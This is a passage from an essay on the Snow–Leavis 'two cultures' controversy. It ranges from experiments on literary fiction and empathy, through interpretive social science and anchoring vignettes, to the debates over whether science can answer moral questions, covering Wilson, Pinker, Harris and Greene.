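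The third realm has two serious difficulties. Leavis would not say what standard the judgements should be judged by. When the critic Roger Poole asked him in 1971 whether some ethical norm lay behind his work, he said there was none, only "Life itself". Joyce, who admires Leavis, agrees that he defined his main terms through one another, and thinks this is consistent with his view of language. That may be so, but two people who still disagree after a long conversation then have no way to proceed except by talking more.

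The other difficulty is that Leavis's conversation requires an educated public with a literature in common, and the Indian peasant it discusses never takes part. When Leavis asks whether the peasant is more alive than an Englishman, he asks an audience in Downing College. GiveWell's survey in Ghana and Kenya had many faults, but its respondents were the people concerned.

### Three critics in 1962

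In *London Letter*, a column for the American magazine *Partisan Review*, the British philosopher Richard Wollheim asked what exactly Leavis had against rising living standards (Wollheim 1962). Leavis might think that a rising standard of living itself harmed culture, in which case Wollheim thought he owed his readers some historical evidence. Or he might object only to people's preoccupation with it, in which case Wollheim asked what right he had to assume that living standards would go on rising once people stopped valuing them so highly. Wollheim admitted that Leavis had expressly disavowed both views, but maintained that he held them anyway.

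Leavis could reply that the harm comes from treating living standards as the final test, and that people can want higher wages without believing that wages settle everything. Most people who ask for a rise are in this position. But if a country turns down some ways of getting richer, some of its people will be poorer than they might have been. Leavis never stated this, and he did not say how much he would give up or who should go without. Wollheim was just as critical of Snow. He called Leavis's lecture the mirror image of Snow's, with the same confusions and only the praise and blame reversed.

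Stephen Toulmin, an English philosopher of science, wrote to *The Spectator* that Leavis had proved Snow right. Toulmin (1962) accused Leavis of treating science, technology and material comfort as one thing. Science in the older sense of natural philosophy is an attempt to understand nature and our place in it. Leavis had said that ignorance of Shakespeare has no scientific equivalent. Toulmin replied that being unaware of what Galileo and Darwin did for human understanding is as serious a defect as not knowing Lawrence and Conrad. He also pointed out that Milton, Donne and Hardy had taken an interest in such things.

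This is a stronger objection to Leavis than Wollheim's dilemma. If the question is what people live by, it matters whether a god made them and whether they share ancestors with apes, and novels alone won't settle that. The objection does less to support Snow, because knowing about Darwin may change what a person thinks a good life is without making the standard of living a measure of one.

The best-known criticism of both Leavis and Snow is Lionel Trilling's June 1962 essay for the magazine *Commentary*, listed as *The Leavis-Snow Controversy*. Trilling agreed with a good deal of what Leavis said but called his tone "impermissible", a word people have quoted ever since. He objected to Snow's treatment of modern literature, and to his apparent hope that scientists in Russia and the West could reach an understanding that would make politics unnecessary. He also found the two opponents oddly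 similar, "alike as two squares" in a phrase the Sydney Review of Books quotes, both quick to dislike anything frivolous or merely elegant. Leavis could not defend modern writers wholeheartedly against Snow because he disliked so many of them himself.

Trilling's more interesting complaint was about the word "culture". He argued that people who think in terms of cultures tend to judge an idea by the style and company of those who hold it. He preferred the older notion of Mind, which belongs to no particular group and lets people ask whether an idea is true. Leavis is open to Trilling's criticism whenever he treats Snow's prose as a refutation of Snow's views, and so is Snow when he says that scientists have "the future in their bones".

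### What historians think the quarrel was about

Some readers have found only rudeness in Leavis's reply. Jacobs, in *The Two Cultures, Then and Now*, calls it "at best inadequate, at worst wholly empty". Historians have recently been more generous. In *The Two Cultures Controversy* (2009), Guy Ortolano calls Snow a technocratic liberal and Leavis a radical liberal, and traces their quarrel to opposed views of how Britain treated talent. On his account they also disagreed about the past, because each man's position depended on a different account of what factories had done to the poor.

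Stefan Collini, who edited Leavis's *Two Cultures?* (2013), places the lecture in a longer argument about modernity and prosperity, and takes its attack on economic growth as a goal seriously. He also thinks Leavis had lasting things to say about intellectual celebrity and about universities that must justify research by its contribution to growth. A year after the lecture, the government's Robbins report on higher education appeared to make the needs of the economy a priority. Collini's reading fits the text better than Jacobs's does, because Leavis asks what growth is for, and that makes the lecture hard to call empty even if he spends most of it on Snow's novels.

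### Sissy Jupe's statistics

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later made a related case that is much easier to argue with. Her book *Poetic Justice* (1995) draws on Charles Dickens's novel *Hard Times* (1854), which Leavis had singled out for praise in *The Great Tradition* (1948). In the novel, Thomas Gradgrind, a believer in facts, brings up his children on statistics. When his daughter Louisa asks how to answer a marriage proposal from a man of fifty whom she does not love, he cites figures on couples of unequal age in England, India and Tartary.

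Nussbaum uses Gradgrind to pick out habits she finds in some economists. He turns differences of kind into amounts of one thing. He adds up these amounts across people and looks for the largest total, as though the boundaries between people did not matter. He takes what people want as given and never asks how they came to want it. A reader of the novel can't do this for long, she argues, because following Louisa means seeing that her marriage lacks something no amount of comfort would replace. Nussbaum wanted the people who build economic models to remember what the models leave out, though she did not want novels to replace economics. Her own work on measuring the quality of life started from that concern.

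The best support for Leavis's case in *Hard Times* comes from Sissy Jupe, a circus performer's daughter at Gradgrind's school. Her teacher tells her that a nation has fifty million pounds and asks whether it is prosperous. She says she can't tell without knowing who has the money. He describes a town of a million people where only twenty-five starve in the streets in a year. She thinks it must be "just as hard upon those who were starved", however many others there are.

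A statistician could accept both answers, though Dickens means them to shame statisticians. The first requires figures on distribution as well as the total. The second is an objection to using a percentage, and Bentham would have objected too, since the starvation of twenty-five people is just as bad in a large town as in a small one. Louisa's question is better evidence for Nussbaum, because even a complete table about other marriages could not show her what this one would be like for her.

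Dickens chose to make Gradgrind a fool and to have him proved wrong. In *Against Ethical Criticism* (1997), the American judge Richard Posner attacked the idea that reading improves people. He argued that well-read people are no better than others, and that Germany's devotion to its literature and music did not protect it from Hitler. Nussbaum can answer that a novel may show a reader a truth that the reader then ignores. But both she and Leavis expected reading to make some difference to how people judge, and psychologists have tried to detect that difference.

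### Experiments on reading fiction

David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported the most famous attempt in *Science* in 2013. They ran five experiments, most of them online, in which people read a few pages and then took a test of how well they could tell what others were thinking or feeling. In the main test, people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four words fits each one. In the first experiment, with 86 participants, those who had read literary fiction scored about 25.9 on average, against 23.5 for those who had read non-fiction. The difference is around half a standard deviation, which is a large effect for a few minutes' reading. Readers of literary fiction also scored higher than readers of popular fiction.

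Several later studies failed to reproduce the result. In 2016, Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues pooled data on 792 participants from three research groups and found no effect. Kidd and Castano objected that some of these participants had not properly read the texts and that random assignment had failed in one of the studies. But in 2018, Dalya Samur and colleagues used the same texts and test in four experiments with 1,006 people and also found no effect. That year, a project that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* also failed to replicate this one.

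Pooled results are consistent with a small benefit from reading fiction. David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 experiments in 2018 and found that reading fiction raised scores on tests of social understanding by about 0.15 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a random member of the comparison group about 54 times in 100. In 2024 Lena Wimmer and colleagues pooled 70 experimental studies covering a wider range of mental abilities and found an average effect of 0.14 standard deviations. The benefit appeared mainly in empathy and in understanding other minds, and mainly when the comparison group had read nothing or had watched fiction instead. They also pooled 114 studies of people's ordinary reading habits and found that those who read more fiction did slightly better on the tests, with a correlation of 0.16. However, the link was strongest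 for verbal ability, and it may exist because clever children read more novels.

Leavis would have had little patience with this research, and some of his objections would have been good ones. Recognizing an expression in someone's eyes is a skill that a con man can use too, and it has little to do with judging whether a life is going well. Reading a few pages in one sitting is not an education. Kidd and Castano also chose their literary texts partly by looking at prizes. That method could admit Snow, whose novels Leavis dismissed, because he won the James Tait Black prize in 1954.

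A newer experiment comes closer to what Leavis taught. Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, asked 400 Americans to do close reading, the detailed study of how a text gets its effects. Each read three poems, by Linda Pastan, Marilyn Nelson and Langston Hughes, picked out features such as a striking word, and explained what they did for the poem. One group worked alone, another saw one interpretation by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and a third could look at three such interpretations. Trained graders marked the explanations from 1 to 5.

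Readers given one AI interpretation scored 0.87 of a point higher on the quality of their explanations than those who worked alone, and readers given three scored 0.59 higher. One interpretation also made people enjoy the poems more, but only if they had never taken a humanities course at college. Three interpretations did not increase enjoyment. About half of the participants given an AI interpretation said they had not used it. Those who did use it, or whose answers overlapped heavily with the AI's wording, scored higher but enjoyed the poems less. College courses added only 0.06 of a point to the quality of the explanations, which was not statistically significant.

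Leavis would have thought the higher marks showed very little. In his view, a reader who borrows an interpretation skips the part that matters, which is responding to the poem and then finding out whether others can agree. The graders could see only the final sentences. The finding about college courses is harder for him to dismiss, since teaching people to read well was his profession, though a single course in any humanities subject is not much training. The graders also agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Training together on a shared set of rules helped, but the result still suggests that people can agree in their judgement of a poem and that someone else can measure how closely they agree.

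A fairer test of Leavis's claim would follow people through years of reading and arguing, then look at how they judged a real question, such as whether to clear a slum. But someone would have to rate those judgements as better or worse, and would need the same ability that was being tested.

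## The case that social life must be interpreted before it is counted

Leavis thought a poem exists only where readers can share an understanding of it. Several philosophers have argued something similar, more carefully, about voting, bargaining and prayer. Leavis objected to judging a society by its figures, whereas these philosophers asked how anyone gets the figures. Anyone counting strikes, prayers or bribes must first decide which events are of the same kind, and on this view that depends on what the events mean to the people taking part.

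### Explaining and understanding

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) gave the position its classic form. He wrote in 1894 that we explain nature but understand mental life. A physicist sees events from outside and has to supply the links between them as hypotheses. But a historian who reads the letters of a minister who resigned after an insult can already see how the insult, the anger and the resignation are connected, because she knows from her own life what it is to act out of anger. Dilthey later relied less on fellow feeling and more on what people leave behind, such as letters, laws and buildings, which other scholars can examine too.

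The British philosopher Peter Winch moved the argument from feelings to rules in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that behaviour has meaning when it follows a rule, and that a person follows a rule only if she could make a mistake that other people could notice. Natural scientists decide among themselves which events to class together, but the people social scientists study already have some classifications of their own. Winch took an example from Luke's gospel, in which a Pharisee thanks God that he is not like other men and a tax collector asks God for mercy. Whether the two are doing the same kind of thing depends on what prayer is, which Winch called a religious question. A researcher who counts them as two prayers has already assumed an answer to that question.

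### A wink and a twitch

In *Thick Description* (1973), the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrowed an example from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A film would show the same movement in both cases. Geertz lists what makes the second movement a wink: the boy makes it on purpose, to someone in particular, to pass on a particular message, in a shared code, and without the rest of the company knowing. Where such a code exists, moving the eyelid on purpose is winking, rather than a separate act that accompanies the wink.

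Suppose a researcher with a camera counts 200 of these eyelid movements an hour in one school and 100 in another. Even if her count is perfect, she can't learn anything about conspiracies from it, since dust in the first school may be causing the extra movements. She has to learn the code that makes a movement a wink before she can count winks.

Geertz was less hopeful about that second step. In a passage quoted by the blog Cultural Studies Now (2017), he calls the study of culture "intrinsically incomplete" and lists "turning it into traits and counting it" among the ways of escaping this. That seems too harsh, because someone who knows the code and then counts winks is asking a narrower question than Geertz would, not escaping the incompleteness.

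### Taylor on voting and bargaining

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor used this argument against the political science of his day. He defined "brute data" as data that nobody can challenge by offering another interpretation. Political scientists thought they had plenty of it. In their view, a hand raised at the right moment in a meeting is a vote, and anyone in doubt can ask the person who raised it. The voter may also think she is defending free speech or saving her party's honour, but a questionnaire can cover that, and her tick beside a statement is brute data just as her vote is. Researchers then look for correlations between ticks and votes. They need some insight to write good questions, but the correlations hold whatever anyone thinks of that insight.

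Taylor accepted a good deal of this. Once we take an institution for granted, he said, we can treat it as a brute fact that somebody voted Liberal. But he denied that we can treat the institution itself as a brute fact. Putting marked papers in a box amounts to voting only among people who distinguish a real choice from a forced one, and a measure that passes from one that fails. He compared these distinctions to what the American philosopher John Searle called constitutive rules, without which an activity would not exist. Without the rules for the queen, people pushing a piece of wood around a board would not be playing chess. Voting depends partly on the language people use to do it, unlike the stars, which would exist whatever anyone said about them.

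His main example is bargaining. In the traditional Japanese village, as he describes it, people highly valued unanimous decisions, which they reached by discussing their differences and adjusting to one another. If two parties had openly pursued opposed aims and pressed for the best terms they could get, they would have destroyed the consensus on which village life depended. The villagers therefore had no use for ideas such as breaking off negotiations or bargaining in good faith. A researcher who counted "negotiations" in such a village and in an American car factory would be counting different things.

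Asking each villager for an opinion would not solve this, because the ideas that make bargaining possible are not opinions that most people hold. Taylor calls them inter-subjective meanings and says they exist in the practice, not just in individual minds. People can share them and still hate each other. Taylor thought the disputes of the Reformation and the American Civil War were so bitter partly because each side fully understood the other. A poll would have recorded their disagreement but not the meanings they shared.

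Taylor admits a problem with his view. We can defend one interpretation only by appealing to others, and if somebody cannot see the sense in any of them, we have no further argument to offer. Leavis's third realm had the same problem. Taylor still believed that an interpretation could be correct or mistaken. Beltoft and Galke (2025), in *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, go further and say that qualitative research does not aim at a single objective truth. If so, it is hard to see how such research could show that a statistic is misleading.

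### Habermas's answer to Snow

If people run their common life in ordinary language, a society must put technical knowledge into ordinary language before it can decide what to do with it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made this argument central to his reply to Snow. *The West German and Italian Left in the "Two Cultures" Debate* (Costa, 2024) traces the reply to a 1966 essay on technical progress and the "life-world", the everyday world that people share before any science describes it.

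Snow complained that scientists and literary intellectuals had stopped talking to each other. Habermas doubted that conversation would achieve much. He observed that physics enters the life-world through what people do with it, and that poets wrote about Hiroshima rather than the conversion of mass into energy. Teaching novelists the second law of thermodynamics would therefore solve very little. Habermas wanted to know how citizens could bring technical power under the control of agreements they reach by talking to one another.

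Habermas thought the chief obstacle was technocracy, by which he meant presenting a political decision as something the technology itself requires, so that there is nothing left to discuss. For example, Snow's engineers might have built a dam in India. They could calculate how much electricity it would produce and how many villages it would flood. But if they called it the only sound option, somebody would already have weighed the electricity against the villages without saying how. Habermas argued that talk of technical necessity conceals such interests and choices. Costa shows that Karl Steinbuch, a German computing pioneer who agreed with Snow about almost everything, gave much the same warning, so one can accept it without being hostile to science.

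Habermas gave the final decision to neither scientists nor humanists. The poet Hilde Domin, by contrast, proposed that scientists check whether the buttons work, while humanists check that whoever presses them is better informed than an ape. Habermas accepted technical reasoning in its own sphere, which Leavis did only grudgingly. But his answer fits Snow's main concern badly, because the hungry people Snow had in mind were mostly not citizens of the countries that had engineers to send, and a debate within those countries would not have given them a say.

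### Weber's two tests

Taylor and Habermas offer little help in choosing between two plausible interpretations. The German sociologist Max Weber had already suggested a way to choose. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he required an account of an action to pass two tests. It must be adequate in meaning, which means it shows why a person in that position would act that way. It must also be causally adequate, which means there is evidence that people in that position usually act that way.

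One of Weber's examples is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend the poorer coin and keep the better one. Anyone can see the sense in that, but only the record of which coins stayed in circulation shows that people behaved this way. Without that record, he thought, the law would be a worthless construction, however obvious it seemed. A regularity without a motive is no better for his purposes, because we would not understand it, however exact and reliable it was.

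The same tests apply to Geertz's example of boys whose winks and twitches look alike. If a boy is signalling to a friend, he should stop when the friend leaves the room. If his eyelid keeps moving at the same rate, he has a twitch, even if conspiracy seemed a convincing explanation.

Winch thought Weber had conceded too much to statistics. He said figures may suggest that an interpretation is wrong, but we then need a better interpretation. He is right that knowing how often each word occurs in Chinese is not enough to understand the language. Similarly, a formula that predicts how people's lives will turn out may not explain them. But anyone who claims to understand Chinese should be able to order a meal in it, and Weber was asking for that kind of check on interpretations.

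### Measuring a difference in meaning

Defenders of measurement can accept most of this and still object to the conclusion. If people mean different things by the same words, a researcher can try to measure how much their meanings differ and adjust for the difference.

The Indian economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people in the state of Kerala live the longest in India but also have by far the highest rates of reported illness. Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, has the lowest rates. Americans report more illness than people in either state. Taken at face value, the surveys would make Bihar the healthiest of the three. Happiness surveys raise a similar doubt, because people may not all use the scale in the same way.

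King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote Sen's example and propose a remedy called anchoring vignettes. They tried it on political efficacy, meaning how much say people have in getting the government to deal with what concerns them. Respondents first rated their own say from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"), then used the same scale to rate five imaginary people, all without clean drinking water. Alison, who has the most say, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks set to win. Jane, in the middle, thinks voting is futile because the government is certain to win. Moses, who has the least say, cannot vote and suffers in silence.

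Every respondent hears the same facts about Moses. If two respondents give him different ratings, the difference must come from how they use the scale. The researchers therefore discard the number a person gave herself and record only where she stands among the imaginary people. An invented case with two of them shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| | Rates herself | Rates Moses | Rates Jane | Position after adjustment |
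|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 4 | 3 | 5 | Between Moses and Jane |
| Second respondent | 3 | 1 | 2 | Above Jane |

The first respondent rated herself higher, but the second has more say by the only standard they share. The result is an ordinal scale. With two vignettes it has five positions, from below Moses to above Jane, and with five vignettes it has eleven.

In 2002, King and colleagues put the questions to 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Mexican voters had recently removed the party that had long governed them, and nothing comparable had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents claimed more say than the Mexicans. In a statistical model that allowed for age, sex and education, the adjustment turned the Chinese lead of 0.67 of a standard deviation into a deficit of 0.36. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents had placed themselves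 below Moses. They had more readily called a small amount of influence "a little say" than the Mexicans had.

The method assumes that each person applies the same standards to herself as to the people in the stories, and that everyone understands the stories in the same way. The first assumption would fail if, for instance, people who feel inferior to Alison demanded more of themselves before claiming "a lot of say". The second would fail if some readers thought of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections.

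A study of eyesight gave the method some independent support. Chinese and Slovak respondents said how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and their raw answers were almost the same in both countries. An eye chart test, given to half of them, showed that the Chinese saw considerably worse, and the adjusted answers showed this too.

Taylor could reply that politics has no equivalent of an eye chart, an independent test against which to check people's answers. The researchers knew the raw ranking was wrong because they already understood what an election meant in Mexico and what the lack of one meant in China. In their stories, they also took for granted opposition candidates, petitions and competing parties. A Chinese villager can follow such a story but may know these things only as ideas from elsewhere, just as the missionary-school pupils in Taylor's example learn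 another society's values without living by them. King and colleagues grant that if a concept means something completely different in each culture, no procedure will make the answers comparable. For that reason, vignettes would not have helped anyone count negotiations in the Japanese village.

Still, the method also raises a difficulty for Taylor. The estimated order of the five imaginary people matched the one the researchers had intended, which suggests that respondents broadly agreed about who had more say. In other cases, people did not share the researchers' understanding. The researchers considered asking how healthy someone is who can run 20 kilometres, but some people interviewed in sub-Saharan Africa said that anybody who would even think of running so far must be peculiar, if not mentally ill. To look for such failures, *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national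 incomparability of survey measures* later used vignettes to measure how differently people in nine European countries use a survey scale. Researchers can thus partly find out how much meaning two societies share, and the answer may vary from one question to the next.

### A difference of kind or of degree

*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on Dilthey's assumption that natural science explains without the sort of understanding a historian needs. It compares nine fields, from theoretical physics to psychology, and finds that scientists in all of them aim at understanding and rely on judgement to get it. A physicist understands a theory when she can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Chemists use ideas such as stability and solubility that tend to lose their meaning when expressed mathematically.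 The historian August Nitschke had made a related point in the German debate about Snow, arguing that preconceptions shape even what experimenters observe. If physics also lacks brute data, that lack cannot be what distinguishes the study of society.

De Regt and colleagues left out history and anthropology and covered only quantitative psychology, so their comparison omits the work most relevant here. Even in quantitative psychology, they found a skill that the physical sciences do not need: imagining oneself in another person's position to see her reasons for acting. Psychologists disagree, however, about whether a good theory requires it.

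The methods of the natural and social sciences therefore seem to differ only in degree, but their subjects differ in kind. Salt dissolves the same way whatever chemists publish about it, but Taylor argued that people's descriptions of themselves are part of what they are, so a person who accepts a clearer account of her conduct may begin to act differently. A Chinese respondent who noticed that she had placed herself below Moses might start to want more say than she had thought of asking for.

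## The case that science can answer moral questions

Snow's reason for feeding the hungry was that it is better for people to live than to die, and he cited no research to support it. Some later writers thought that what is good for people is a fact about them, much like their blood pressure, and that scientists can investigate it. If they are right, ethics belongs to the same body of knowledge as biology.

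### Wilson on where morality comes from

In *Consilience* (1998), the American biologist Edward O. Wilson argued that science can answer moral questions. The Victorian philosopher William Whewell used the word "consilience" for the "jumping together" of unrelated facts under one theory. Wilson hoped to connect physics, biology, psychology, the arts and ethics by chains of cause and effect.

Wilson (1998) uses incest as an example in *The Coherence of Knowledge*. If two people live closely together during the first 30 months of either one's life, they rarely feel attracted to each other later. Researchers have found the same pattern in every other primate whose sexual behaviour they have studied closely. Wilson infers that an inherited aversion came first and that societies turned it into a taboo.

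Wilson explained cooperation in a similar way. A Stone Age hunter who left a band of five to hunt antelope alone would get five times as much meat if he succeeded as he would from sharing a kill, but his chance of success would be much lower and the others would resent him. If the tendency to cooperate is partly inherited and cooperators leave more children, feelings such as remorse and compassion will spread. Societies, in his account, then turn these feelings into customs, laws and divine commands. He concluded that "ought" is "just shorthand for one kind of factual statement", about what a society first chose or was forced to do and then codified.

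Alter, in *E.O. Wilson on the Foundations of Ethics*, objects that Wilson confuses where a belief came from with whether it is justified. If evolution had gone differently, so that torturing children for fun helped people survive and societies adopted the practice, Wilson's definition would imply that people ought to torture children. Incest raises the same problem. Two adopted children who grow up together will probably feel a sexual aversion to each other, and a brother and sister separated at birth probably won't, but their feelings don't settle whether it would be wrong for either couple to marry.

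Wilson had also drawn a very different conclusion from the same evidence. The New Atlantis' *The Evolutionary Ethics of E. O. Wilson* cites a 1986 essay in which he and the philosopher Michael Ruse argued that our genes deceive us into thinking morality is objectively binding. If the same evolutionary account can support both a science of ethics and the view that objective ethics is an illusion, choosing between them requires something beyond that account.

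Wilson is more convincing about practical matters. People who write moral codes should know what human beings are like, including the suspicion of strangers that he thought evolved alongside loyalty. But he accepted that a good code suppresses some natural drives and follows others. A biologist may be able to say how hard it would be to suppress hostility to strangers, but she has to make a moral judgement to say that people should suppress it and keep their compassion.

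The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed an alternative in *The Hedgehog, the Fox, and the Magister's Pox* (2003). He argued that complex systems have properties nobody could predict from their parts, and that human evolution depended on accidents, so no one will derive the humanities from biology. He also pointed out that Whewell himself had kept ethics separate. Gould wanted the sciences and the humanities to be equal partners, each with authority over its own questions. He had earlier divided science from religion in the same way, assigning facts to science and the meaning and conduct of life to religion.

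### Pinker and Wieseltier

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected Gould's division. In *Science Is Not Your Enemy*, a 2013 essay for *The New Republic*, he argued that religious moralities rest partly on factual claims, and that many of these are false. Trial by ordeal, for example, depended on the belief that God would protect the innocent, and had no point once people stopped believing it. Pinker wrote that scientific facts do not dictate values by themselves but "certainly hem in the possibilities".

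Gould also held that facts cannot dictate morals, so the two men disagreed less than Pinker's tone suggests. But Pinker is right that facts cannot be kept out of ethics. He adds that researchers can settle political questions that people usually argue from anecdotes. On his reading of the data, peacekeepers tend to keep the peace, terrorists tend not to get what they want, and non-violent movements tend to succeed, which is relevant to anyone deciding how to resist a dictator.

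To get from facts to a morality, Pinker adds two convictions that he considers beyond dispute. One is that everybody cares how their own life goes, and the other is that people affect one another and can negotiate rules. He thinks these point towards maximising the flourishing of humans and other sentient beings. To his credit, he states these convictions openly, but they do not establish that conclusion. Taurek could accept both and still toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five. People negotiating rules might choose to protect each person's rights instead of maximising total flourishing, and animals can't negotiate.

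Leon Wieseltier, the magazine's literary editor, replied within weeks in *Crimes Against Humanities*. He starts by claiming that the place of science in life is not a scientific question. He accuses Pinker of counting all careful reasoning as science, which makes even Kant a scientist. Philosophers and historians, he argues, also debate openly and test their claims. He also holds that the values in a religious tradition often survive its factual mistakes.

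The history of witch hunts gives both Pinker and Wieseltier some support. People still wanted to protect their neighbours from malice after they stopped believing in witches, as Wieseltier would expect, but they no longer burned people for witchcraft, which supports Pinker. Wieseltier's opening claim is harder for Pinker to answer, because no experiment could show that people should maximise flourishing. However, Wieseltier says little about how people should settle a moral disagreement once they agree on the facts.

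### Harris's argument

The American writer Sam Harris, who trained as a neuroscientist, made the boldest claim in *The Moral Landscape* (2010), which he subtitled *How Science Can Determine Human Values*. Harris (2011), in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, summarises his reasoning, which comes to this:

1. Morality and values depend on conscious minds, because such minds can experience well-being and suffering.
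2. Conscious minds and their states are natural phenomena and obey the laws of nature.
3. Therefore moral questions have right and wrong answers, which scientists could in principle discover.

Harris asks readers to imagine the worst possible misery for everyone. He thinks that if the word "bad" means anything, it applies to that. Other ways of living are better, some much better, and he pictures them all as a landscape with peaks of well-being and valleys of suffering. There may be many peaks, so two very different societies could both flourish. But most moral disputes are not between two ways of flourishing, and he is sure that the Taliban are not leading anyone towards well-being.

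The first premise may mean only that nothing would matter in a universe without minds. Most people would accept that, but it doesn't follow that well-being determines which actions are better. Chess depends on minds too, yet the best move isn't the one that makes the players happiest. Harris's conclusion requires a stronger reading of the premise, that one action is better than another exactly when it leads to more well-being. Someone who thinks it wrong to frame an innocent man, even to prevent a deadly riot, will reject that reading.

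### Hume's gap and Moore's question

The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers describe what is the case and then, without explanation, start saying what ought to be. A conclusion about what we ought to do needs a premise about what we ought to do, unless a premise contains a word such as "cruel", which both describes and judges. For example, "we ought to buy these nets" does not follow from "these nets prevent malaria" without the added premise that preventing malaria is worth the price.

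Harris (2014), in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, answers that "ought" is only a way of describing consequences. To him, "You shouldn't lie" means that lying needlessly complicates people's lives and undermines trust. He adds that nobody is obliged to be good, just as nobody is obliged to know what π is. This closes Hume's gap, but only by giving up moral obligation. A man who knows exactly how much pain his lie will cause and tells it anyway has made no factual mistake, yet most people think he was obliged not to tell it.

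The English philosopher G. E. Moore gave a second test in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If someone asks whether a bachelor is unmarried, they don't understand the word. But a person who understands every word can still ask whether something that increases well-being is good, for instance when a crowd enjoys a hanging. Moore concluded that "good" does not mean the same as "increases well-being" or any other phrase that names a natural property.

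Moore's test does not rule out that goodness is the same thing as well-being, because two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. In 1750 a person could understand the word "water" without knowing that water was H₂O. However, chemists learned what water is made of by splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen and recombining them, and nobody has described a similar experiment for goodness. If researchers proved that the hanging had increased total well-being, people who thought it wrong would not have to change their minds.

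### The comparison with health

Harris's best-known defence is a comparison with medicine. His critics say that no scientific finding shows we should value well-being, that nothing can persuade a person who doesn't care about it, and that nobody can define or measure it precisely. Harris replies that all three complaints apply equally to health, yet nobody doubts that medicine is a science. The standard of health even varies from person to person. A 30-inch vertical leap is no cause for concern in most people, but a professional basketball player who could jump 40 inches last week would have reason to see a neurologist.

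Comparing well-being to health answers two of the complaints. A smoker who doesn't care about his lungs has not refuted the link between smoking and cancer, and someone who doesn't care about well-being has not refuted the facts about what harms it. Doctors can tell that smallpox is worse than a cold without a unit of health, so we can know that some lives go terribly without a unit of well-being, even if finer comparisons need a scale that may not exist.

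The objection about value still stands. In 2013 Harris offered $2,000 for the best short essay against his book, and $20,000 for any essay that changed his mind. More than 400 people entered. The judge was Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher who had argued in a review that Harris builds an "ought" into his foundations. Blackford chose an essay by Ryan Born, a philosophy teacher from Atlanta, and Harris published it in full in *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014). Born points out that medicine is by definition the attempt to promote health, so anyone with a different aim isn't practicing medicine. But a person who puts honesty or fairness above well-being is still doing ethics, because ethics includes choosing what to aim for.

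Doctors do not settle how much health matters, either. They can tell a climber her chances of dying on Everest, but not whether the summit is worth the risk, and they cannot tell GiveWell how to weigh two children's lives against eight children's feet.

Harris replied that every science takes something for granted. Physicists cannot prove the value of logic and evidence without relying on both, and he thinks it is just as basic that universal misery is bad. That is plausible, but it settles very few moral questions. He also imagines a button that would make everyone on earth more fulfilled without making anyone worse off. Nearly everyone would press it, but actual policies leave some people worse off, and people who would press the button still disagree about those policies.

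He has another argument, about people who want the wrong things. He imagines a dictator whose cognac tastes less sweet unless millions are starving outside his palace. If scientists could alter the dictator's brain, the dictator would realise what he had been missing. But the same technology could make the starving content to starve. They too would approve of the change afterwards, so such approval is no evidence that the operation improved a person's values.

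In a review that Harris quotes, the philosopher Thomas Nagel said it is as obvious that universal misery is worse than universal happiness as it is that elephants are larger than mice. But he also called it nonsense to suppose that a physical fact must make the moral claim true. Similarly, the physicist Sean Carroll (2011), in *The Moral Landscape*, says that people who misunderstand the world will make moral mistakes, but that this does not make morality a part of science. In his reply to Born, Harris said he would not mind if readers accepted moral truths without calling the search for them a science. That is a large concession, because his subtitle claims that science can determine human values. It leaves him with a philosophical theory that he has to defend against rival theories in the usual way.

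### Greene's scanner and Berker's objection

The American psychologist Joshua Greene took a less direct approach. He thought facts about the brain could discredit some of our moral intuitions, although he did not derive a morality from those facts. In one of the two well-known cases he used, you are driving a runaway trolley towards five workmen and can turn it onto a track where it will kill only one. In the other, you are on a footbridge and can stop the trolley only by pushing a very large stranger into its path. Most people think you may turn the trolley but may not push the stranger, although either act would kill one person and save five.

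In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. Dilemmas that involved attacking someone up close produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. In a 2004 study of harder dilemmas, people who approved of sacrificing one person to save several showed more activity in areas associated with abstract reasoning and self-control. Greene concluded that emotion leads us to refuse such sacrifices, reasoning leads us to accept them to save more people, and the two compete.

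The evidence from response times is mixed. In a 2001 study, people seemed to take longer to approve of a personal attack than to reject one. But a later reanalysis traced much of the difference to a few questions to which nearly everyone quickly answered no, such as whether to kill an unpleasant boss. In a better-designed 2008 experiment, some participants had to watch for a particular digit in a stream of numbers while they considered each case. The extra task added about three-quarters of a second to answers that favoured the greater number, but it did not slow refusals or change how often people gave each answer.

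Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer went on to argue that we should distrust the refusal to push one man to his death to save five. In their view, the thought of pushing him triggers an emotional reaction that evolved when people could hurt each other only at close range, whereas the judgement that five deaths are worse than one does not depend on such a reaction.

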